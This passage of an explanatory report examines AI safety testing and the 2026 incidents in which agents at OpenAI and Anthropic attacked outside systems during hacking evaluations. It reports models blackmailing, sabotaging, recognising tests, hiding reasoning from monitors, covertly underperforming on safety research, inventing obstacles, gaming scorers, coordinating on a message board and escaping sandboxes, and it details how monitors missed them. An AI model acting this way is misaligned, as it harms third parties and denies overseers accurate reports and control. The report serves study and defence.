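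*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how the company tried to correct this. It first generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in them. It later tried adding ethical reasons to the refusals. It also tried a quite different approach, training the model on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing somebody for a crime. A token is a word or part of one.

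| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Refusals in similar scenarios | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More refusals with ethical reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

By these scores, 85 million tokens of refusals worked as well as the advice. But training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did better in the audits too, although its training data looked much less like the tests. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like scenarios risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

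Two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, received some of this test-like training. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also differ in other ways.

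The earlier Sonnet 4 also behaved much better in one sabotage test when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it gave the AI another name. Its safety training seems to have applied partly to a character called Claude, so a test that always used that name would have made the model look safer than it was.

Anthropic has said that its newer models no longer show the blackmail behaviour. But in the summer of 2026 it ran new simulations on models from six developers, looking for other serious misbehaviour by AI agents, and found some (Anthropic, 2026).

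### Screening the training data

Developers also screen data before training a model on it. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested a screen similar to those Anthropic uses. They asked Claude to write training examples that would pass the screen but still make a small research model misbehave, and let Claude practise against the screen.

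Infobae's *Anthropic logró que Claude escribiera textos "inocentes" sobre apicultura y lucha libre* (2026) reports that each set contained up to 5,000 examples. The researchers rejected a set if the screen flagged more than 10% of its examples or more than 100 in total, which is 2% of a full-sized set. They then checked whether the retrained model would, for instance, sabotage a monitoring system, blame a colleague or plant faults in software. After enough attempts, Claude produced sets that passed the screen and caused broader misbehaviour than known harmful data sets did.

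Balcells Obeso and colleagues deliberately favoured the attacker. Claude had full access to the screen, its examples did not have to resemble real training data, and Anthropic uses other defences as well. The experiment therefore does not measure how often harmful data gets past a screen when nobody is trying to defeat it. The result fits a wider pattern in AI security, in which defences that held against a fixed set of attacks have failed against attackers who adapted to them.

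A harder problem for screening is that the same example can do little harm in one training set and more in another. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a safeguard called inoculation prompting. Developers sometimes have to train on examples of bad behaviour, such as cheating on a task to satisfy an automatic grader. With inoculation prompting, they attach an instruction to these examples that openly asks for the cheating. The aim is for the model to associate cheating with that instruction and behave normally without it.

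The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on sets of 970 examples. Some examples showed cheating and included the special instruction. The rest were the model's own ordinary answers to similar tasks, with an ordinary instruction. The researchers then asked the model unrelated questions, and another AI model judged whether the answers were misaligned.

| Training data | Misaligned answers with the special instruction | With an ordinary instruction |
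|---|---|---|
| All cheating examples | 6.7% | Similar to the untrained model |
| 20% cheating, 80% clean | 15.7% | 4.5% |

Replacing four-fifths of the bad data with clean data more than doubled the misbehaviour, but only when the special instruction was present. Clarke and colleagues suggest that when every example has the instruction, the model can't separate its effect from that of the task. It learns to associate most of the cheating with the task, so little of it carries over to unrelated questions. Clean examples of the same task break that association, and the model learns to associate the cheating with the instruction instead.

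The effect depended on the type of clean data. When the researchers used mathematics problems instead, the rate of misbehaviour with the special instruction was 6.0%. They built the data for the experiment, used small models and reported each run at its worst point, so 15.7% is not an estimate of the risk in any commercial system. Still, a developer who tested a model trained only on the cheating examples, or who tested the mixed model only with ordinary instructions, would have found almost nothing wrong.

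Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely. In another 2026 study that Clarke and colleagues summarise, Dubiński and others tried three standard remedies for this: mixing in harmless data, training further on good behaviour, and inoculation prompting. All three suppressed the misbehaviour on ordinary prompts, but it returned when a prompt contained cues from the original training. This resembles Gonen and Goldberg's finding, except that here researchers could observe the bad behaviour itself rather than only traces of it.

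### Models that recognise a test

A good score is also misleading if the model behaves better because it recognises the test. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic and two outside organisations tested the model in September 2025, and about 13% of the time it openly showed that it had recognised the test, much more often than earlier models did. In one case it told an automated auditor that it thought it was being tested and would prefer honesty about what was happening.

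Models can recognize a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic's researchers looked inside the model. They found internal patterns associated with fake or suspicious content, which had grown stronger during training. When they suppressed such patterns, the model mentioned tests much less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Recognizing tests therefore accounted for some of the improvement in its scores, and the rest appears to have been real.

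Anthropic favours a fairly innocent explanation, that noticing a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. Even if this is right, the scores would not be much more reliable, because the model would not get that reminder in real use. Sonnet 4.5 is also one of the two models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling its blackmail tests, and that training may have helped it recognise them.

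A model can also behave worse when it knows it is being graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Richard Qi and others at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. It did no worse than the normal model on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot, so a developer who ran only ordinary tests would have passed it. But when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible, they could get it to do things it had refused before.

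Developers can also look for evidence in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. Training can make this evidence unreliable too. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model went on cheating but stopped mentioning it. Developers therefore try not to reward or penalise a model's reasoning, though Anthropic has done so by accident.

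Visible reasoning is less dependable in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that when researchers asked the models to change how they reasoned in chains of moderate length, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases and Sol in 16.1%. Astra also sometimes wrote less reasoning when it had information that somebody was monitoring it.

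Astra nevertheless looked safer in other tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it produced about half as many flags for serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have had half as many faults, or the monitors may have caught a smaller share of them. For example, a model with 125 faults would produce 100 flags if the monitor caught 80% of them, but only 50 if it caught 40%. But in simulated security work run separately by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra went beyond its authorised task and completed an attack on a third party in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Stating the limits more explicitly made this much less frequent.

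OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests. The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, and more often left known obstacles out of reports on its work. The commentator thezvi argued in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that similar scores therefore meant OpenAI was losing ground. That may be too strong, because a model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave worse elsewhere. But if the new model recognises more tests, an unchanged score is weaker evidence that its behaviour in real use is unchanged.

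OpenAI's researchers found another hidden fault while using GPT-6 Astra for their own safety research. The model abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist, and in most of these sessions its reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform. OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. The researchers then gave the model matched programming tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work on AI capabilities. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, reports that Astra met about 10% of the hidden requirements on tasks described as safety research and 16% on those described as capabilities work.

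Marcus Williams of OpenAI thought the most likely explanation was that the model treated the safety tasks as suspicious but avoided refusing them openly. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits that explanation. Williams also called the case an example of how misalignment might become harder to detect as developers remove its visible forms. Critics make the same claim in the third link of their argument, but it remains a hypothesis, since OpenAI has not shown that training against open misbehaviour produced the hidden kind.

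### Hazards outside the assigned task

A narrow test can also give a misleading score, even if nobody has trained the model to pass it. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 short radiology cases. Each described a lung nodule (a small growth) and a more urgent finding, such as a collapsed lung that was putting pressure on the heart. Four models mentioned the urgent finding almost every time when asked to report everything significant, but often left it out when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule.

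| Model | Urgent findings reported in a nodule work-up |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% |

The models completed the requested work-up in 91% of cases, so they would have scored well on a benchmark that assessed only the nodule. But the request for a detailed work-up did not forbid a warning, and a doctor who made it would surely want to hear about a collapsed lung. In another condition, Shin told the models to mention nothing except the nodule, and none of them mentioned anything else. Their silence in that condition can fairly be described as following instructions.

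More advanced models did not reliably solve the problem. GPT-5 omitted the urgent finding in every usable answer to the work-up request, though technical failures left only nine cases to compare. Claude Opus 4.8 reported the finding at least 83% of the time, even when Shin explicitly told it not to.

In this small experiment, a second model caught all the urgent findings that the first had left out of its 24 narrow reports. Shin gave the second model each report with the original case and asked what was missing. The second model also raised three false alarms on 24 cases without an urgent finding. Shin composed the cases from templates and used AI models to judge the answers, so hospitals would need to test this method on real patients before relying on it. AI safeguards should probably not rely only on a monitor instructed to look for one kind of harm, although Shin did not test monitors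 directly.

### Fixes that carried over

Technical tests revealed every fault described here. Gonen and Goldberg found the leftover bias with a classifier, and Anthropic found the limits of its training through its own audits. Critics who cite these results as a reason to distrust technical methods rely on such methods for their evidence. Without these tests, a company would have the same faults but know less about them.

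Some fixes also worked in situations very different from the training examples. Besides the advice conversations, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Together, the documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one set of tests, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the documents' benefit lasted through later training by trial and error. The results come from one company's models, and 19% is still a high rate of blackmail.

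In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested a larger number of fixes in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten faults, including deception, flattery and invented facts. For each fault, the agents tried to improve a model's scores on three to five benchmarks, and the researchers hid one more from them.

They also designed the scoring to discourage narrow fixes. For each benchmark, they calculated the share of the gap between the original score and a perfect score that the fix closed. They then took the geometric mean of the shares, which is the nth root of their product for n benchmarks. If a fix closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third, the ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is only 20%. An agent therefore gains little by raising scores on some benchmarks and neglecting another.

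Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the best fixes closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. On the secret benchmark, the top fix beat the untrained model for all ten faults. Fixes also reduced the faults in almost all open-ended audits, in which an AI auditor converses with the model over several turns. They worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This agrees with the experiment on blackmail training and suggests that the variety of the measures matters a great deal.

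A later review found that the agents had tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 runs. Anthropic notes that the audits are only a proxy for real-world misbehaviour, and that nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. In some later runs on larger models, the agents optimised the audit scores directly, so those scores can no longer serve as an independent check. Chen and colleagues also limit their main conclusion to faults that researchers can already describe and measure well, which excludes hidden faults.

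### How to tell a cure from a cover

A fix can cure a fault, reducing it wherever it could do harm, or cover it, reducing it mainly where somebody is measuring. If misbehaviour falls by 95% in the tests that guided the fix and by 90% in other tests, the fix is probably a cure, but if it falls by only 5% in the other tests, the fix is mostly a cover.

The second kind of test only works if developers keep it out of both training and the choice of which fix to release. If they try 50 fixes and release the one that scores best on a secret test, they have started to select for high scores on that test, even though no model trained on it. Chen and colleagues therefore used the secret benchmark to choose among the leading fixes, then tested the winner with the audits, which had played no part in the choice.

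Another check is to change a detail that should make no difference, such as the AI's name in the story or a statement that someone will grade the answer. If behaviour changes, the fix may depend on that detail. The same check can reveal bias that a single answer would not show. In research by Owain Evans that Qureshi describes, Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not when the company was Google or OpenAI.

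Researchers can also look for the fault inside the model, as Gonen and Goldberg did with embeddings and Anthropic did with test recognition. This evidence is harder to interpret, because information about gender inside a model is not in itself discrimination, and a model may need information about deception to avoid deceiving people. Finding such information is a reason to test how it affects the model's behavior.

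Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as one known trick for getting past a model's refusals. It becomes dangerous when the test was meant to sample a broader problem and the developer has no other way to measure that problem. Anthropic's researchers kept looking after their score improved. But a company that stopped looking would have had nothing to publish, so published experiments probably understate how often companies stop.

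## Investigations of the 2026 incidents at AI developers

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of the agents' hacking ability. Both companies had meant to isolate the tests from the internet. The investigations that followed show what staff relied on, noticed and decided, which experiments on models cannot reveal. The main weakness of these investigations is that each company supplied most of the account of its own conduct.

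### What OpenAI relied on

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which a model has to exploit a software vulnerability and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do without the filters that stop customers from using them for hacking, so it ran the evaluation with no such filters. The sandbox therefore had to contain whatever the agents tried. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the environment as "highly isolated".

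OpenAI deliberately left one opening in the isolation. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it through Artifactory, a service on its internal network that could reach the internet. Many agents used this service with the same login.

OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations.

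### What staff saw before the breach

The trouble began in training on 12 May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, although OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to make Artifactory fetch things from the internet for them. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates on which people noticed.

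| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage remained unaware of the board |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
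| 4–6 July | Artifactory failed under the agents' activity, and responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it | They took it offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared login and blocked the known route |
| 7 July | No new warning | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity involving Artifactory's access rights | About five and a half hours later, responders began stopping the runs |

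The agents regained internet access just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, using a different route through the rebuilt service. Later that day they started a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July, while investigating its own alert.

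The decision on 27 June to let the run continue looks worst in hindsight. Responders had linked the scanning to the evaluation and knew that the agents were using Artifactory to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI has not explained the decision. One plausible reason is that an alarm about hacking is easy to dismiss during a hacking test. Staff at Davis-Besse could similarly attribute the acid in the air filters to another leak they already knew about.

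OpenAI's account also fits what Barkett and colleagues call structural secrecy. One team saw the message board in May and on-call staff identified it in June, but the leaders who dealt with the outage in July did not know that it existed or what it meant.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely agrees, though its wording varies. It wrote in its technical report, published on 26 August, that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a blog post published the same day that they "should have".

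### Whether the quick repair delayed understanding

Critics of technical fixes would expect the repair of 5–6 July to have hidden the real problem, and some evidence suggests that it did. Staff treated the event mainly as a software flaw. They blocked the route to administrator access, reported the flaw to the software's maker and restarted the evaluations within about two days. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, which would have reassured anyone who looked. The rebuild also cleared the message board, the most visible sign that the agents were cooperating, although OpenAI kept a copy of the old storage.

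None of this addressed why the agents had attacked Artifactory. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model in the incident and found that the model had increasingly probed its surroundings as training went on, sometimes earning rewards by doing so. Repairing one service could not change that behavior. OpenAI concedes that when it resumed the evaluations, the wider implications of the message board and the internet access "were not yet understood".

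However, the repair cannot account for most of the 54-day delay from 26 May to 19 July, because 40 days had passed before anyone began it. People had already seen the behaviour twice without recognising its importance. The outage helped, because it was the only event before 19 July that led staff to cut the agents off, even briefly. If Artifactory had withstood the load, staff might have noticed the problem even later.

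Restarting the evaluations did more harm than repairing Artifactory. OpenAI could have fixed Artifactory and kept the evaluations off until it knew why agents with separate tasks were leaving each other notes. It had recently taken a similar approach with another model, as *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes. After seeing failures that its evaluations had missed, the company stopped internal use of a long-running model, then built new evaluations and added monitoring before restoring limited access. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thezvi found even this response inadequate and warned that a developer who keeps patching the latest fault is "sitting on a time bomb". That warning applies more to the Artifactory repair than to OpenAI's handling of the long-running model.

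### What outside investigators could examine

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published the fullest outside account of the agents, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, many after writing in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task.

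One of METR's findings complicates the case for adding checks, because agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automatic scorer that OpenAI had never built into its version of the test. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and expected a scorer to examine how they had obtained each flag.

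That is not a good reason to leave checks out. If the agents had known there was no check, they might have submitted the flags immediately, and OpenAI would have recorded cheating as skill. Removing impossible tasks is a better way to avoid both outcomes. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other.

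OpenAI set tight limits on this investigation. The three researchers spent six days on its premises, over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the sighting in late May and the alert on 19 July. It also excluded its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies from their remit, and it could remove non-public information from their report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions, except where METR says otherwise. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but it admits that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its editing.

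The researchers could not question the internal model behind most of the attack. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they had to delegate most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part. Those agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. METR spent about $400,000 worth of computing on the analysis and could not rule out that the model had misled it.

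METR's report is therefore good evidence about what the agents did but provides almost none about the actions of people at OpenAI. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI hired, helped confirm the technical findings, but the public account of what staff saw and decided still comes from OpenAI.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, starting on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet.

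Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. In fact, the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests. Claude therefore didn't have to break out of the test environment to reach the internet.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with the same name and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so that it was available. An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

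In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. Staff had found the records in August while gathering material for METR. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and then tried to abandon the task, but the command for giving up failed because of another configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into a third party's machine.

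Anthropic then searched about 481 million records from tests and training, and found no other case as serious. It had taken about seven months to notice the January break-in, and about three months to notice the oldest of the other three. The two companies it managed to reach in July had not noticed either.

The first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, so a casual check could have missed them. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. A random sample of 1% would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and even a 10% sample would have had only about a 47% chance. The open connection would have been much easier to find, because an engineer could have tested for it before any agent started work, without knowing what an agent might do with it.

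Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It had needed several layers, including clear limits in the prompt, a procedure for confirming that the sandbox was sealed, and monitoring that could intervene during a run.

The prompt made matters worse. A model's own restraint is also a layer of protection, and a model that believes it is in a simulation has less reason to hold back. The open connection made the prompt false, so one mistake both removed the barrier and weakened the model's caution, which is known in defence in depth as a common-cause failure.

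Anthropic's later experiments show how much an accurate prompt might have helped. The researchers replayed part of the Opus 4.7 incident from shortly before the attack, with and without small changes. In unaltered replays, the model acted against the real company about 69% of the time. This fell to about 23%, mostly harmless browsing, when a notice on the company's system said that access was forbidden, and to zero when the operator prohibited access. Mythos 5 was less responsive. Stronger hints that its surroundings were real did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

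### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. It said Claude had attacked real systems because it had been misled into thinking they were part of the exercise. By September Anthropic had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the internet was real, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said.

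The first explanation called for a much easier fix, closing a connection rather than retraining a model. If Anthropic had stopped investigating then, it would have fixed the sandbox but not the fault in the model, much as OpenAI did in early July. But it continued and publicly corrected itself within about two months, which suggests that a quick technical explanation need not prevent a deeper one.

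In April 2026 Anthropic had started a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and pausing most new product features. It admits that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. A test made up of fictional companies had seemed to carry little risk. This was a narrow kind of organisational complacency, since the company took security seriously in general but did not look for the danger in its evaluations.

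### Training tasks that reviewers let through

Anthropic had also been trying to remove flaws from the tasks it uses to train its models. Some tasks could be solved only by cheating, and others rewarded cheating. By the spring of 2026, the company was producing tasks faster than its systems could vet them. In April, it froze all changes to the tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the vetting system. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of the tasks then in use and removed those tasks until they were fixed.

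Even so, some flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic reports that automated monitors had flagged them and human reviewers had dismissed the flags as false alarms. This is nearly the opposite of operator complacency, because the reviewers trusted the monitors too little. The result was the same, since the problem continued after a safeguard had detected it.

Dismissing a flag can be sensible when most flags are wrong. If one flag in ten is correct and each takes an hour to investigate, finding a flawed task takes about ten hours, and a reviewer with a deadline may well decide that it is not worth the time. The right choice depends on how much damage a flawed task does, which no individual reviewer is well placed to judge.

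Anthropic has some evidence that the damage can be large. Its researchers put the version of Claude that they had deliberately trained on flawed tasks into a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic reports that this model attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models did. The researchers deliberately made the attack easy, so the result reflects the model's willingness to attack rather than its skill. It suggests that the month-long freeze was worthwhile and that a dismissed flag can matter a great deal later.

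### A test with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a different sort of incident on 4 August. During its own tests, Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and, as in the other tests, Anthropic's usual protections against hacking were off. False confidence in a sealed sandbox therefore cannot explain the incident. It suggests that closing every accidental route to the internet would not have been enough, because some tests need internet access, and their safety then depends on how the model behaves and on whoever is monitoring it.

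### Whether the missing safeguards would have worked

Defenders of technical safeguards have a good reply to the critics: most of the safeguards were off, so they did not fail. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also says that the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than 100-fold when a model runs with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get, and that a second model reviewing risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the transcripts OpenAI tested.

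If these claims hold, the incident is mainly an argument for using more safeguards. But OpenAI tested the safeguards after the event, and states that it had specifically improved the monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. The monitor's results on this incident may therefore overstate how well it would do on future ones.

An alert also has to lead to action. OpenAI received one on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and allowed the run to continue. An alert a day before the breach would have helped only if staff had responded differently.

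The 100-fold figure comes from preliminary experiments. If it held, about seven agents would have attacked Hugging Face instead of roughly 700. Seven might have achieved very little, since the agents depended heavily on one another's discoveries. But a single agent found the exposed passwords that let the others in, so the damage might not have fallen 100-fold.

Counting every missing safeguard as a remedy is also a problem, because some, such as filters against hacking, cannot simply be left on during a hacking test. When Anthropic ran its filters on its own incidents, they would have stopped all three that it studied in depth. But they reacted to the opening instructions, which describe an exercise in attacking computers, so they would have blocked the legitimate test along with the real attacks.

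Monitoring and clear instructions do not interfere with measuring a model's hacking ability. An evaluator can watch the model's reasoning without changing its capabilities, and can tell it which systems are off limits while still letting it attack the permitted one. The need to measure hacking ability therefore explains why the filters were off, but not why nobody was watching for agents that left the exercise.

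Anthropic's other results show how uneven such protection can be. A classifier that blocks risky actions in its coding product would have stopped 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of those of the internal research model, whose attack looked much like an ordinary exercise. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The figure rose to about 50% when the researchers showed the monitor only the model's actions, without its reasoning, because the monitor had accepted Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was simulated.

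### One trusted control or too few controls

The critics say organisations rely too heavily on technical fixes, while their opponents say these companies had too few. The two explanations can look identical after an accident. A company has too few controls if it lacks protection it needs. It relies too heavily on one control if its confidence in that control is why it lacks others or ignores signs of trouble.

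Both companies took the extra risk of running capable models with protections switched off because they trusted a sandbox to contain the models. This was a reasonable form of risk compensation, since the tests could not otherwise have measured the models' full abilities. Their mistake was not making sure that the sandbox could contain them.

The charge of overreliance against Anthropic is fairly strong even without hindsight. Testing the connection before each evaluation would have taken minutes, a small effort compared with the expected harm from an open connection, which would have exposed strangers to a model with orders to attack. The confusion with Irregular may also be an example of the shirking that Sagan described, but Anthropic's account does not establish that.

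OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about, so its original design is better described as having too few controls than as showing overreliance. Overreliance is a fair description of what OpenAI did after 5 July. It then knew that the agents had taken over the one service connecting them to the outside, so another failure was plainly more likely than it had assumed. Yet it restarted the same kind of test with the same kind of opening and still did not monitor the agents' reasoning.

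The claim that safeguards made people watch less has less support. Neither company reports that it used to monitor these tests closely and then stopped. Their monitoring had never properly covered the tests. To show that isolation caused this gap, an investigator would need records of someone proposing to monitor the tests and being told that the sandbox made it unnecessary. Neither company has published any such records.

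The incidents also provide no comparison with tests run without safeguards. When Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations, it found no case in which a model had broken through its own sandbox software to reach off-limits outside systems. Models had exploited some configuration errors but had not compromised anything beyond the sandbox. Like other accident investigations, these began with failures, and runs in which the sandbox held received less attention.

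### What the developers changed

Most of the remedies are technical, but some of them change who has to make a decision and what they have to prove.

| What went wrong | What the developer changed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents escaped through a service they all shared | OpenAI removed the service from these workloads and is adding two separate layers of network control |
| Nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning | OpenAI now requires monitoring in training and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
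| OpenAI's staff let a run continue after an alert | They must now pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false |
| Anthropic's test machines had an open connection | Evaluators must confirm that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation, and have the model try to escape under supervision |
| Prompts told Claude it had no internet access | Prompts must now tell the model not to use the internet, whether or not it could |
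| Some tasks had no legitimate solution | Evaluators should confirm that each task can be solved |

OpenAI also paused part of its training and, as of late August, was still holding back its largest planned run. Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also began tightening the rules for when reviewers can dismiss a flag on a training task.

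OpenAI's 30-minute rule addresses the decision of 27 June most directly. Staff seem to have needed a reason to stop the run that day, but now they need a reason to let a run continue. Before the Challenger launch, the burden of proof had shifted the other way, onto those who wanted to delay the launch.

The rule's success will depend on the quality of the alerts. If most are false, the people on call may learn to dismiss them quickly, as Anthropic's reviewers did with flagged tasks. The rule also won't apply to anything the monitor misses. An outside review by METR later found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring as it stood in July, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown automatically. That would prevent a repeat of 27 June, but somebody would still have to find out why the agents had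 misbehaved before restarting them.

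## Studies of how organisations learn from failures and near misses

In July 2026, OpenAI repaired its compromised software service and restarted the same tests within about two days, without knowing the underlying cause of the error. Since the 1970s, management researchers have studied how organisations correct errors without finding their causes. Their work bears on the critics' fourth link, that organisations with safeguards learn later, because it shows how often organisations learn from small failures.

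The American management theorist Chris Argyris used the term single-loop learning for correcting an error without questioning the underlying goals and assumptions. Double-loop learning involves questioning those assumptions too. In an example quoted in *Single loop learning*, Argyris described a thermostat that turns on the heat whenever a room drops below 69°F as a single-loop learner. To do double-loop learning, the thermostat would have to ask why it was set to 69°F and whether another temperature would be more economical.

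An engineer who finds that an AI agent has reached a forbidden website can block the site. Double-loop learning would mean also asking why the agent looked for a way out, or whether the test needs a network connection. Most errors need only correction, since a company that reconsidered its assumptions after every failed command would get little done. The concern is with organisations that rarely reconsider their assumptions at all.

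### Nurses and workarounds

Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, measured how often people go further. They observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours and recorded 194 failures: 28 errors, such as forgetting a patient's medication, and 166 problems that interrupted a nurse's work, such as missing supplies or information.

For 93% of the problems, the nurses did only what they needed to do to continue caring for the patient, without looking for the cause or telling anyone who could remove it. Tucker and Edmondson used a lenient standard for the other 7%, counting any attempt to draw attention to the problem.

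In a typical case, a nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen and took some from another unit. Her patients got clean beds, but the people responsible for the linen never heard about the shortage, and the other unit may then have run short. In a rare exception, a nurse who returned a specialised bed that a colleague had sent to the wrong unit also phoned the colleague's manager to explain the mistake. She began by saying that she didn't want to get anyone in trouble.

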